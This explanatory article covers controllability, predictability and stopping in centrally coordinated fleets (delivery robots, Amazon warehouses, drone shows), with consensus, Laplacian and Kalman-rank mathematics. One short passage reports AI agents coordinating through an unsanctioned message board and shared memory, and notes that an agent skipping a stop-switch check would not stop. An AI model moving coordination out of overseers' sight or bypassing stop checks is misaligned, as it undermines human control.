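# Controllability and predictability of centrally coordinated multi-agent systems

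## What is a centrally coordinated multi-agent system?

A centrally coordinated multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles or computer programs whose members act on signals that pass through one controller or one shared channel. A fleet of delivery robots is a familiar example. Serve Robotics, a Californian company, has about 2,000 sidewalk robots, more than 500 of them in Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods*, 2026). Each robot does most of its work alone. Cameras and lidar (a laser range sensor) map the pavement, and onboard software decides whether to cross or yield and how to get around a construction site (Jacobs, *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*). A robot that gets stuck signals a remote pilot or a "robot wrangler" on the ground for help.

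An *agent* is a robot, vehicle, device or program that senses, decides and acts at least partly on its own. Serve's robots fit this definition, but a wheeled robot that a person constantly steers from a distance hardly does. Whether a kind of product qualifies can change. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) describes a new model from the rival firm Coco Robotics that runs by itself, whereas the company had previously relied on remote human drivers.

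A company might run 500 such robots with one dispatch program that receives the restaurants' orders and assigns the deliveries. The dispatch program is the *central controller*, the one program or person that decides what the agents should do. Its messages travel through the company's server and a mobile network. That route is the *central channel*, the shared path by which messages reach the agents, whether or not anyone in particular decides what it carries.

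Over the channel, the dispatcher can send either an *individually addressed command*, such as an order for robot 212 alone to collect a meal, or a *broadcast*, one identical message to every robot, such as a storm warning. Separate commands allow finer steering, but every additional independent signal takes bandwidth and engineering, as *Particle Computation* (2014), a paper on very large groups of simple robots, points out. For robots too small to carry a computer, a broadcast is often the only practical option, according to *Per-Agent-Safe Navigation of Globally Driven Robot Collectives via Affine Field Design* (2026). Robots can still move differently in response to the same broadcast. For example, "Go to your nearest charger" sends 500 robots in many directions because each starts from a different place.

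### Who decides, and what the agents hear

Engineers mostly sort these systems by who makes the decisions. In the most centralized arrangement, **a controller plans every move**. *Artificial Intelligence and Systems Theory* defines this arrangement for cooperative robots as one in which a single machine gathers data from every team member, makes all the decisions and sends out the commands. A dispatcher of this kind would tell robot 212 when to leave the kerb and how fast to cross.

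The advantage of central coordination is that the controller can see the whole system. *The Power and Perils of Centrally Controlled Logistics Robots*, an article in the trade magazine Transport and Logistics ME, gives two warehouse examples: the controller can decide the order in which robots use a narrow aisle instead of letting them compete for it, and it can reroute every robot affected by a spill at once. The drawback is that the system depends on one machine. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey by Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), notes that central coordination concentrates computation and communication at the controller. A failure there can affect the team, and the load can become a constraint as the number of robots grows.

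Our delivery fleet is more loosely coordinated, in that **a controller sets goals and the agents act locally**. The dispatcher names an address and the robot finds its own way there. *Autonomy and Perception for Space Mining* (2021) applies the same division of labour to rovers. Each rover localises itself, drives and digs without instruction, but a central coordinator service manages the switch between tasks, so that the excavator does not start digging and depositing before the hauler has parked. Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model chooses the next step. Their dispatcher can be an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among others and combines their results.

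Papers in this area use the same terms inconsistently. The space-mining paper calls its design "decentralised", although every change of task goes through a central service. Karam and colleagues use the word for any team whose robots choose their own actions from local information, whether or not they exchange messages. *Artificial Intelligence and Systems Theory* reserves "distributed" for teams that process data locally but leave the decisions to one robot, while the space-mining paper uses it for teams with no central control. According to *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), control in practice ranges from strongly centralised to purely decentralised, with many gradations between, so a system's label is weak evidence about whether it has a controller. It is safer to ask who picks the next task and what stops working when a given machine fails.

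A group can also have **a shared channel with no controller**. On a message board, every agent can post and read without anyone having to assign tasks. Delivery robots could similarly mark blocked pavements on a common map, which other robots would use to plan detours. Researchers call this *stigmergy*, coordination through the traces that actions leave in a shared medium. They first used the term for termites building nests. *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (2026) formalizes it as a loop in which no agent has to address another. An agent observes the medium and selects an action, the action changes the medium, and the next agent observes the changed medium.

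For language-model agents, the medium is often an ordinary work tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the examples of a shared document, a code repository and a task queue. The people who set it up may not recognize it as a channel. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents with a common writable store can coordinate through it even when nobody has told them to collaborate or that the store is shared.

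A system whose agents communicate through a shared board can still have a coordinator. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents a "blackboard" system in which the agents communicate only through the board, but a control unit reads the board and selects which agents act in the next round. A coordinator can also emerge without being appointed. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and METR estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that one of them sent about a tenth of all task assignments during the periods when it was active.

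Finally, in **a swarm**, each member receives messages only from its neighbours, so no message reaches everyone at once. A delivery robot in a swarm would have information about what robots within radio range were doing, but not about those across town.

Swarms matter here mainly because they are the subject of so much research on *emergence*, the appearance of group-level patterns that no single agent's program contains. Swarm roboticists usually define swarms by the absence of a central controller. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), for example, write in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* that robot swarms "are not centrally controlled" and that their collective behaviour arises exclusively from local interactions. A designer who wants a certain group behaviour can therefore program only the individual robots and must work out which programs will produce it, a difficulty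 the field calls the micro–macro link problem. The designer of a fleet with a dispatcher can also intervene at the dispatcher.

Findings about swarms therefore do not automatically apply to centrally coordinated systems, or the reverse. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, argue that a swarm has no common-mode failure point, meaning no shared cause that could make many robots fail at once, because its control is completely decentralised. That argument does not hold for a system with a central dispatcher. It seems a little strong even for swarms, since robots that run the same program also share its bugs. Winfield and colleagues also say that swarm designers want emergence, whereas in conventional engineered systems, including other multi-robot systems, an emergent property is a bug to fix. They knew of no commercial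 swarm in real-world use when they wrote, so the evidence on swarms comes largely from research demonstrations, while companies already run centrally coordinated fleets in public streets and warehouses. Some swarm research should still apply, because robots with a common dispatcher also meet on the same pavements and get in each other's way. But results about how order spreads from neighbour to neighbour may be of little use for understanding a group whose members all receive the same message in the same second.

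### State, input, feedback and delay

Control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering systems, uses the same few terms to describe all four arrangements. A system's *state* is the list of quantities that, together with later outside influences, determine what the system does next. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics describes a warehouse robot's state by its position, its heading, its goal and whether it carries a load. A fleet's state combines the states of all its robots. An *input* is anything from outside the system that changes its state, such as the dispatcher's commands.

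*Feedback* means that the controller measures the state and uses the measurement to choose the next input. It does not need to measure much. *On Steering Swarms* (Barel, Manor and Bruckstein, 2019) describes a scheme in which an outside controller measures only the average position of a swarm and broadcasts one signal computed from it. The agents follow a local rule and have no memory and no information about their own location, yet the controller can guide the group to a chosen destination. The scheme falls between two of the arrangements above, because local rules hold the group together and a central broadcast moves it.

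*Delay* is the time between a change in the state and the arrival of the input that responds to it. Coco's new robot can travel at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes, so at full speed a one-second-old position report is off by almost six metres. A controller that bases its correction on the old position may send the robot the wrong way. In warehouses, late decisions cause hesitation and unnecessary stops, according to Transport and Logistics ME.

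The simplest model that holds these pieces together is the linear one:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state, u is the input, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The matrix A (a table of numbers) describes how the state changes without input, including how the agents affect each other. The matrix B describes how the input affects each part of the state. The rate of change at any moment is the sum of these two effects.

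Addressed commands and broadcasts correspond to different choices of B. For example, suppose two identical robots are on a straight street at positions x₁ and x₂, and each drives at the velocity the controller orders. With separate commands, dx₁/dt = u₁ and dx₂/dt = u₂, so the controller can move each robot to any position on the street. With a broadcast, both rates equal the same u, so no sequence of broadcasts can change the gap x₁ − x₂. *Particle Computation* makes the same point about identical robots in open space, where any signal shifts the whole group alike. Control theorists call a system controllable if its inputs can drive it from any state to any other, and they have a general test for this that uses only A and B.

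Engineers use the linear model because they can solve it, and because small departures from steady motion often follow it fairly closely. The model is an approximation, since real robots queue, turn corners and wait at lights.

The matrix A does its work when agents respond to each other. The standard example is the *averaging rule*, or consensus, by which each agent repeatedly moves its own value towards its neighbours' values. Karam and colleagues list flocking, rendezvous and distributed estimation among its uses. In one common form, with x_i for agent i's value and a small fixed step ε:

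new x_i = x_i + ε × (sum of x_j − x_i over all neighbours j)

Suppose that three delivery robots drive in a line at 3, 3 and 9 km/h, that each hears only the robots directly ahead and behind, and that ε is one third. After one round the speeds are 3, 5 and 7. After two they are about 3.7, 5 and 6.3, and they keep approaching 5, the average of the starting speeds. Information travels only one link per round, so the first robot did not change speed in the first round, when its only neighbour was still driving at 3. A dispatcher could broadcast "drive at 5" to all three robots in one message, but a mistaken "drive at 50" would reach them just as fast.

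If two-way links connect the whole group and the step is small enough, the averaging rule always leads to agreement. The rule has no outside input, so in the linear model u = 0, and A describes which agents receive information from which others.

### Steering, foreseeing and stopping

When a company says its fleet is under control, it may mean that the controller can steer the agents, that a person can predict what they will do, or that a person can stop them. People often confuse these claims, but knowing whether one is true is not enough to know whether the others are.

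A controller can steer the agents if some sequence of inputs would get them where they should go. A fast program may find that sequence even if no human could follow its reasons. Amazon's warehouses show that centrally steered agents can still be hard to predict. A central coordinator issues the robots' tasks, and Amazon has records of what each robot did. Even so, the interaction of hundreds of robots produces congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves, according to *DeepFleet*. Amazon Robotics trained four models to forecast this traffic and tested them 60 seconds ahead on seven warehouse floors held out of the training. The best model missed the robots' positions by 8.7 metres on average, even with the most favourable alignment in time. Its estimate of the share of time that robots lose by getting in each other's way was off by only about 3 per cent. The amount of congestion a minute from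 now may therefore be fairly predictable even when the position of a particular robot is not.

Stopping depends on different machinery again. A stop command has to reach the agents, usually through the very channel that may have failed. Designers therefore give each agent a *fail-safe default*, the thing it does when it loses contact or cannot decide. Transport and Logistics ME describes a trend towards robots that keep enough autonomy to stop or avoid a collision without the central system. The imaginary fleet of 500 shows how the answers vary with the channel and the default:

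| Condition of the fleet | Can the controller steer? | Can a person foresee? | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate orders, good link, dinner rush | Yes, each robot to its own address | The destinations, but the jams outside restaurants only roughly | Yes, one robot or all of them |
| Broadcast speed commands only, identical robots on open ground | Only as one block | Yes, quite exactly | Yes, but only all together |
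| Dead link, default is to stop on the spot | No | Yes, the robots stand where they were | They have already stopped, and nobody can move them off a crossing from a distance |
| Dead link, default is to finish the delivery | No | Roughly, from the last orders | Only on the street, robot by robot |

In a group that has a channel but no controller, stopping may be the easiest of the three to build in. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes coding agents that coordinate through a shared board and must check a stop switch before every write. Whoever throws the switch does not need to understand what the group is doing or what it will do next. But the switch only stops an agent when the agent checks it, so an agent in the middle of a long computation continues until its next write, and an agent that skips the check does not stop.

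## How can one signal move thousands of agents at once?

A broadcast acts quickly on a large group because no agent has to wait for another to pass the message on. To see how much this matters, suppose that 100 delivery robots drive around a ring road and that each hears only the robot ahead and the robot behind. They use the averaging rule to agree on a speed, but they adjust continuously instead of in rounds. With x_i for the speed of robot i, the rule becomes

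dx_i/dt = (x_{i−1} − x_i) + (x_{i+1} − x_i)

Robots 100 and 1 are also neighbours, which closes the ring. Now suppose instead that the robots ignore each other and a dispatcher broadcasts a target speed r. Each robot closes its own gap to the target:

dx_i/dt = r − x_i

Under the broadcast, every gap shrinks as e^(−t), so about 37 per cent of it remains after one unit of time. Engineers call this period the *time constant*. It is the same for ten robots as for ten thousand, because the equation does not include the number of robots. On a ring of n robots, the slowest part of the disagreement decays at the rate 2 − 2cos(2π/n). For n = 100 that is about 0.0039, and the time constant, which is one divided by the rate, is about 253. If a unit of time is one second, a gap shrinks to 1 per cent in under 5 seconds with the broadcast and in more than 19 minutes on the ring. A ring of 1,000 robots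 has a time constant of about 25,300, because ten times as many robots take roughly a hundred times as long.

This comparison understates the ring's disadvantage, because averaging only brings the robots to the mean of their starting speeds, whereas the broadcast carries a new instruction. If the instruction has to enter the ring through one robot that stays at the target speed, the time constant for the other 99 is about 1,013.

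### The graph Laplacian and its second eigenvalue

The rate 2 − 2cos(2π/n) comes from the *graph Laplacian* L, a matrix that records who hears whom. Each agent has a row whose diagonal entry is the agent's number of neighbours, with −1 in each neighbour's column and 0 everywhere else. On the ring, every row has one 2 and two −1s. The averaging rule for the whole group is dx/dt = −Lx, which is the linear model with A = −L and no input.

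Suppose the robots' speeds, measured from the average, form one smooth wave around the ring: x_i = cos(iθ), with θ = 2π/n. Half the ring is too fast and the other half too slow. Multiplying by L gives, for robot i,

2cos(iθ) − cos((i−1)θ) − cos((i+1)θ) = (2 − 2cos θ) × cos(iθ)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number. The wave is an *eigenvector* of L, and the number is its *eigenvalue*, which here is the rate at which the wave fades. This rate is small for a long wave because neighbours have almost equal speeds. Each robot therefore corrects its speed only slightly, even though robots on opposite sides of the ring have very different speeds. A zigzag pattern, in which every second robot is too fast, fades at rate 4.

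The smallest eigenvalue of any Laplacian is 0, and it corresponds to the pattern in which all agents agree and nothing changes. The second smallest, λ₂, corresponds to the disagreement that lasts longest, so it determines how long the group takes to agree. If the network has two parts with no link between them, λ₂ is also 0 and the parts never reach a common value.

The ring is an unusually slow network, and other groups without a centre can agree faster. If each of the 100 robots heard all the others, λ₂ would be 100 and they would agree faster than under the broadcast, but this would take 4,950 links. If each robot had links to just three others, chosen at random across the city, λ₂ would very probably settle near 0.17 however large the group became, giving a time constant of about 6. A star-shaped network, in which one hub exchanges values with everyone else, has λ₂ = 1, so it matches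 the speed of the broadcast with 99 links, the fewest that can connect 100 agents. The centre's advantage is therefore high speed from few links, and a well-designed network of neighbours can come fairly close to it.

### The load on the centre

Both equations assume that messages use no bandwidth and arrive at once. In practice, delay can turn quick corrections into oscillation, and the centre has to handle the traffic. A broadcast takes the same bandwidth however many agents receive it, but the bandwidth needed for reports back grows with every agent. If 20,000 agents each report their position ten times a second in a 100-byte message, the channel to the centre must carry 160 megabits per second, while a broadcast of the same size and frequency needs 8 kilobits per second. A controller that broadcasts without feedback can therefore serve an enormous group with little bandwidth, but it has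 no information about which agents obeyed. Farrell (2026), in *The differences between decentralized and centralized power in swarm robotics*, notes that messages also multiply in decentralised swarms, whose members must keep exchanging routes and decisions.

Computation can grow even faster than traffic. If each warehouse robot has four possible moves (drive forward, turn, handle its load or wait), two robots have 16 combinations of moves, and the number of combinations for 500 robots is 302 digits long. Planning programs therefore have to take shortcuts, such as planning the robots one at a time in order of priority. According to *DeepFleet*, such methods often do well with simplified robots but struggle to scale once the model includes realistic motion and physical constraints.

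Amazon can run a very large fleet within these limits because each warehouse floor coordinates its own robots, so no single controller has to plan for all of them. Amazon has announced its millionth robot and counts more than 300 facilities, an average of at most about 3,300 robots per facility. The floor's coordinator assigns a robot a shelf or package to collect and a place to set it down. The robot then drives from one marked location to the next, docks under a shelf and lifts it, or ejects a package from its conveyor belt. Presumably, at least the motor control for these movements runs on board.

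Amazon expects its DeepFleet models to help coordinate this traffic and improve the robots' travel time by 10 per cent, but the published tests measured forecasts, not operational gains. The tests suggest that central software may not need data on the whole floor to predict each robot's next move. A model that used data on only the 30 nearest robots, along with nearby objects and floor markers, had about half the position error of one that used data on the entire floor, with roughly a ninth as many parameters. The smaller model was also trained on about seven times as much data, which may explain part of the difference.

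### One computer and 22,580 drones

Drone displays seem to be the purest case of one machine moving thousands. On 3 February 2026, the Chinese company EHang flew 22,580 drones over Hefei, a record for drones airborne at the same time from a single computer. EHang (2026) announced the flight as a validation of its "command-and-control capabilities". A display in May flew 33,615 drones, but Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* describes its control as distributed. According to DroneXL (2026), most large shows use several computers, each coordinating part of the formation, whereas EHang's central controller has to model the full swarm in real time.

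A display computer can do far less than that. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), an accident report by Australia's transport safety investigators, describes a system from another Chinese maker, Damoda. Designers draw the flight paths beforehand in separate software. The crew imports the paths into a control program on one laptop and uploads them to the drones over Wi-Fi. Each path is a series of timed waypoints and colour changes, which the drone follows independently after the launch command. The drones pass within about 1.5 metres of each other and have no collision-avoidance sensors. They stay apart by keeping to their timed positions, using satellite positioning and a correction signal from a ground station that reduces the error to centimetres.

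During the show, the laptop displays the drones' errors and can send commands, such as an order to hold position, but it does not steer each drone from moment to moment. Most of the coordination happens before take-off. Li (2026) reports in *How a spectacular aerial show brought Chinese drone tech to the fore* that the designers of a 10,183-drone formation in Texas repeatedly simulated the animations to check that the drones kept safe distances. EHang's announcement does not describe how its computer and drones divide the work, so the Damoda system is only a guide to how the record flight worked. The Damoda system does show that thousands of agents can move together with almost nothing passing through the central channel during the flight, if they all received compatible plans in advance.

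### The same average, a different spread

A shared signal also changes how failures are distributed. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, an average of 10 fail per day, whether they fail independently or together. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so most days have between 7 and 13 failures. If one shared cause makes them all fail, there are no failures on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the remaining day. The standard deviation is then 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5.

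Real fleets have both kinds of failure. Suppose that a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent:

| Cause of failure | Average failures | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 30 failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent for each agent | 10 | 3.1 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| One tenth shared, the rest independent | 10 | 31.5 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Entirely shared | 10 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |

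A company with crews to collect 30 stranded robots could handle independent failures almost indefinitely. But if there were even a small risk of one cause stranding every robot, the same crews would eventually have to collect the whole fleet. The company might not detect this risk from its records, because years of ordinary days with about nine failures look much the same whether or not the shared cause exists. A larger fleet does not help either, because it reduces the spread of independent failures as a percentage of the fleet but not the spread from a shared cause.

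The drone displays provide a rough real-world contrast. At Hefei, only about 25 drones, or roughly 0.1 per cent, failed to lift off. If drones dropped out independently at that rate, a display of 500 would lose about one drone every two shows. The Melbourne display that the ATSB investigated lost 427 of its 500 drones in a single flight on 14 July 2023. The two displays involved different failures and different aircraft, so they do not measure the same risk, but independent faults are very unlikely to have caused the Melbourne losses.

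The shared cause in Melbourne was wind. All Damoda drones had the same wind limit of 8 metres per second, and the swarm met winds of more than twice that over the harbour. Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were showing errors that put them out of position. Drones collided and strayed out of the permitted area. About two and a half minutes after the launch command, the ground computer lost its connection to almost 400 of them within 20 seconds, so the pilot lost their reports when they were most needed. Still, 73 drones did not end up in the water. A shared cause in the open air does not affect every agent equally, so the all-or-nothing case in the table is an extreme.

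### Shared software as a common input

The Melbourne pilot ordered the swarm to hold position, and the copilot shut off the motors of one drone that was flying away. Most of the lost drones, however, descended because their onboard programs switched to failsafe modes. Under one rule, a drone that crossed the boundary of the flying area was to turn back, and to shut off its motors if it remained outside. Each drone applied such rules independently, but all the drones had the same rules, and the wind triggered them in many drones at nearly the same time.

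Shared software can act as a common input even when the central channel carries no signal. If every agent chooses its action with the same program f, so that u_i = f(x_i), then agents in similar states will choose similar actions, much as if they had received a broadcast command. Suppose the clock software on 500 delivery robots has a fault that stops a robot at midnight on 29 February. All 500 will stop together without receiving any signal. If the fault instead appears only when a robot meets a rare kind of kerb, the robots will stop one at a time on different days. A common program therefore produces a common failure only when many agents meet the trigger at the same time. An engineer needs to know both how many agents run the same software and which conditions could reach all of them at once.

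For language-model agents, much of the common program is in the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that the model uses to compute its output. A thousand agents running on one model have the same weights, even if they work for different companies and cannot communicate. When they receive similar text, they tend to make similar choices and mistakes. Different instructions and randomness in word choice weaken this tendency but do not remove it.

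A software update can itself trigger a fault. If a company updates all its robots at the same minute, any fault in the new program's start-up routine affects them all at once. Updating ten robots first would limit the fault to those ten. Data files can have similar effects. In December 2024, a falling drone seriously injured a child at a 500-drone display in Orlando, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. US investigators found that the show's position was misaligned by 7 degrees and that several drones had not properly received a launch file, as DroneXL (2025) reports. If a whole flight plan is rotated by 7 degrees, a drone 100 metres from the pivot ends up about 12 metres from its intended place. Drones that all receive the same rotated plan still keep their distances from each other, but they lose that protection when some of them lack the current file.

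Improvements can spread the same way. Damoda uses one control program for all its drone types, and the program's third version added a display of the highest wind speed affecting any drone in the swarm. The Melbourne crew had this version but did not know about the display, which gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told investigators that seeing the figure would probably have led to the show being stopped. The ATSB recommended an active alert, and Damoda replied that it was considering one for a future release. Such an alert would reach every crew that installs the new version, including those that have never noticed the wind display.

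## When can a central controller steer every agent?

A controller can change the speed of 500 delivery robots within seconds by broadcast, but it may be unable to give each robot a different speed. Rudolf Kalman published the general test of controllability for the linear model dx/dt = Ax + Bu in the early 1960s.

### Kalman's rank condition

For a system with N state variables, the test puts N blocks side by side in one matrix:

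C = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

The system is controllable if and only if C has rank N. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its columns that point in independent directions. B holds the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately. AB holds the directions in which that push spreads once the agents respond to it, and each later block adds another round of responses. Blocks after A^(N−1)B never add a new direction, so C can end there. If the rank is below N, no input can move the state in some directions. For example, a system with three state variables might never leave a certain plane, as the review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) illustrates.

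Take two identical robots that each close the gap to a broadcast target speed, as on the ring road. Each follows dx/dt = u − x. B is the column (1, 1), and AB is the column (−1, −1), which is the same direction reversed. The rank is therefore 1. Subtracting one robot's equation from the other's gives

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂)

The input u cancels out, so the controller cannot affect the difference in speed, which fades at its own rate. With 500 robots the rank is still 1, so the controller cannot affect 499 independent differences. If each robot's state includes its position as well as its speed, the rank can rise to 2, but the fleet then has 1,000 state variables.

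Now suppose that the controller steers only one robot, the leader, and that two others follow it in a line. Robot 1 hears the leader and robot 2, while robot 2 hears only robot 1. The leader drives at whatever speed u the controller orders, and the followers use the averaging rule:

dx₁/dt = (u − x₁) + (x₂ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

Here A has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, −1), and B is the column (1, 0). The product AB is (−2, 1), which points in a different direction from B, so the rank is 2. The controller can therefore bring the followers to any pair of speeds with a single signal, even though robot 2 receives no signal directly from the leader. This works because robot 2 reacts later than robot 1, and the leader can use that lag.

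However, the manoeuvre may be strange. Suppose both followers drive at 4 km/h and the controller wants robot 1 at 3 km/h and robot 2 at 5 km/h. The controller can do this in two units of time by starting the leader at 7.5 km/h, raising its speed to about 9.2 km/h and ending with it reversing at 6.5 km/h. The followers have the desired speeds only for an instant, because robot 2 is already slowing towards robot 1's speed. They can hold only equal speeds. If the leader cannot reverse, the controller cannot reach the target, because followers that start at equal forward speeds never reach a state in which robot 2 is more than about 1.62 times as fast as robot 1. Kalman's condition assumes that inputs can take any value, and it does not guarantee that the agents can stay in a state once they reach it.

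### Symmetry around the leader

If the leader is in the middle of the line instead, each follower is linked only to the leader. Both followers then obey dx/dt = u − x, which is the same as the broadcast case, with rank 1. The three robots are therefore controllable when the leader is at the end of the line but not when it is in the middle, even though the number of links is the same.

In 2004, Herbert Tanner asked when one member acting as leader can steer the rest of a group that follows the averaging rule. He found a necessary and sufficient condition based on the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, as *Graph-Theoretic Characterizations of Structural Controllability for Multi-Agent System with Switching Topology* (2012) recounts. Deleting the leader's row and column from the Laplacian L leaves a matrix L_f, and each eigenvector of L_f is a pattern of follower speeds that fades at a single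 rate. The leader can steer every follower if no two patterns fade at the same rate and its signal excites each of them. When the leader is the middle of three robots, the condition fails because the leader's signal raises both followers' speeds equally and so cannot excite the pattern "robot 1 faster, robot 2 slower".

Rahmani, Ji, Mesbahi and Egerstedt developed a version that an engineer can often check by looking at a drawing of the network, in *Controllability from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (2009). A group is *leader symmetric* if it is possible to swap some of the followers without changing the pattern of links or moving the leader. A leader-symmetric group is never controllable. To see why, let x be the followers' state and Px the same state after the swap. Both obey the same equation with the same input, so subtraction gives

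d(x − Px)/dt = A(x − Px)

and the input is gone. Followers that can trade places, and that start alike, stay alike.

A group without this symmetry may be uncontrollable too. Suppose six robots drive in a line and robot 2 leads. It has one follower on one side and four on the other, so no swap leaves the network unchanged. But under the averaging rule, the quantity y = x₁ − x₃ − x₄ + x₆ satisfies dy/dt = −y whatever the input. The leader therefore has no effect on y and can steer the five followers in only four independent directions. A leader at the end of the line, such as robot 1, could steer every follower, however long the line.

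*Structural Controllability of Multi-Agent Networks* (2016) reports an exact test by Ji and Egerstedt that covers such cases. The group is uncontrollable if and only if L and L_f share an eigenvalue. In the line of six robots with robot 2 as leader, both have the eigenvalue 1.

*Graph-Theoretic Characterizations* concludes that too much information exchange may damage controllability. If every robot hears every other, the followers are interchangeable, and the leader can control only their average. Noor (2021), in *A Review on Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems Using Switched Networks*, reports more broadly that when links are fixed, a leader that acts equally on every follower cannot control the group, however the followers are linked to each other. A dispatcher that broadcasts to a whole fleet is a leader of this kind.

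Broadcasts and dense networks produce the fastest agreement, but they give a single leader the least control over individual agents. A long line led from its end is fully controllable, but it is one of the slowest networks to respond. A designer who wants both speed and individual steering will usually need more than one signal.

### How many agents need a signal of their own?

Kalman's test is hard to apply to large real networks. The powers of A can contain extremely large or small numbers, so rounding errors spoil the calculation. Also, often nobody knows exactly how strongly one component affects another. In the 1970s C.-T. Lin introduced *structural controllability* to avoid both problems. It uses only a map of which links exist and treats their strengths as free parameters. A system is structurally controllable if some choice of nonzero strengths makes it controllable, in which case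 almost every choice does.

According to Lin's theorem, a system is structurally controllable unless it contains an agent that no signal can reach or a *dilation*, a set of agents that take their signals from a smaller set of sources. Two robots that receive signals only from the same dispatcher form a dilation because they have one source between them.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási used this theory in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011) to count how many separate signals a network needs. The agents that must receive their own signals are the *driver nodes*, and their minimum number is

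N_D = max{N − |M*|, 1}

N is the number of agents, and |M*| is the size of the *maximum matching*, the largest set of one-way links in which no two links share a starting agent or share an ending agent. The driver nodes are the agents that no link in the matching points to.

Suppose robot 1 passes orders to robots 2, 3 and 4, and robot 4 passes them on to robot 5. One maximum matching consists of the links 1→4 and 4→5. It cannot include the other two links because they also start at robot 1. So N_D = 5 − 2 = 3, and the controller can send its signals to robots 1, 2 and 3. If it sent a signal to robot 1 alone, robots 2 and 3 would respond to the same orders in a proportion that the controller could not change.

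The number of signals the controller needs depends heavily on the shape of the network. If the same five robots formed a one-way line, the matching would contain all four links and one signal would be enough. If robot 1 passed orders directly to the other four, the matching would contain one link, and the controller would need four signals.

When Liu and colleagues applied their method to real networks, they found that the number of driver nodes depended mainly on how many links each node had. Sparse networks with a very uneven distribution of links were the hardest to control. The driver nodes tended not to be the hubs. A signal that enters at a hub reaches many agents but moves them together, so it cannot steer each one separately.

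In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011), Cowan, Chastain and colleagues objected that the model behind these counts assumes a node's state never changes unless something else in the network changes it. Most real components have dynamics of their own. For example, a neuron without input returns to its resting activity, and proteins degrade. Cowan and colleagues added a term −p_i x_i to each node's equation, where p_i is the rate at which the node returns to rest. This term is mathematically a link from the node to itself. In the five-robot example, the five self-links form a matching of size 5, so N_D = max{5 − 5, 1} = 1. A single signal at robot 1 is now enough for structural controllability, because robots 2 and 3 can respond to the same orders at different rates.

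The right count for a fleet depends on what the controller steers. A parked robot's position does not drift back to a resting value, so Liu and colleagues' assumption fits positions fairly well. A speed that returns to a set value has its own dynamics, so the objection applies to it. However, Cowan and colleagues concede that their added term may be negligible when control has to act much faster than the nodes' own dynamics. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) changes the model in another way, placing the dynamics on the links instead of the nodes, and obtains significantly different results for the same real networks.

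Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that a single signal can control a network "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks such as power grids, and took it as evidence against relying on structural controllability. They thought engineers should instead ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable.

Structural controllability holds for "almost every" choice of strengths, but the exceptions may be normal in a warehouse robot fleet. The exceptions are exact matches, such as two robots that return to rest at the same rate. Manufacturers create such matches on purpose when they build robots to one design and install the same program on all of them. The averaging rule also gives every link the same strength.

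### Control energy

A yes-or-no test cannot measure how difficult a manoeuvre is. A common measure is the *control energy*, the sum of the squares of the input over time. It need not be physical energy: a speed order of 10 counts as 100 even if the robot barely drains its battery. For a system that moves in steps, with x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), engineers calculate it from the *controllability Gramian*. After T steps this matrix is

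W = BBᵀ + A(BBᵀ)Aᵀ + … + A^(T−1)(BBᵀ)(Aᵀ)^(T−1)

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. If the system starts at zero, the least energy that takes it to a target state x_f is x_fᵀW⁻¹x_f. Among all targets at distance 1 from the start, the most expensive one costs 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of W. If λ_min is zero, the system is uncontrollable. If λ_min is positive but tiny, the system passes Kalman's test, yet some states need enormous inputs.

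*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) describes a chain of n agents in which each agent's next value is half its predecessor's current value, and the controller sends its signal only to the first agent. The chain passes Kalman's test for controllability at any length, but the worst-case energy is 4^(n−1). If the agents are robots and the values are changes in speed, the controller must tell the first robot to speed up by 512 km/h to raise the tenth robot's speed by 1 km/h, or by 524,288 km/h to do the same for the twentieth. In the ten-robot chain, the second robot would have to speed up by 256 km/h, the third by 128 km/h, and so on.

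Other networks have the same problem. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in any stable network with equal influence in both directions, the worst-case energy grows at least exponentially with the size of the network if the number of agents receiving their own signals stays the same. To keep the energy bounded, that number has to grow in proportion to the network. Suppose a network of this kind has 1,000 agents and the largest eigenvalue of A is 0.9. With signals to 10 agents, their formula gives a worst-case energy of at least about 220 million. With signals to 100 agents, the lower limit falls to about 1.3. The actual energy may be higher, but no choice of input can bring it below these limits.

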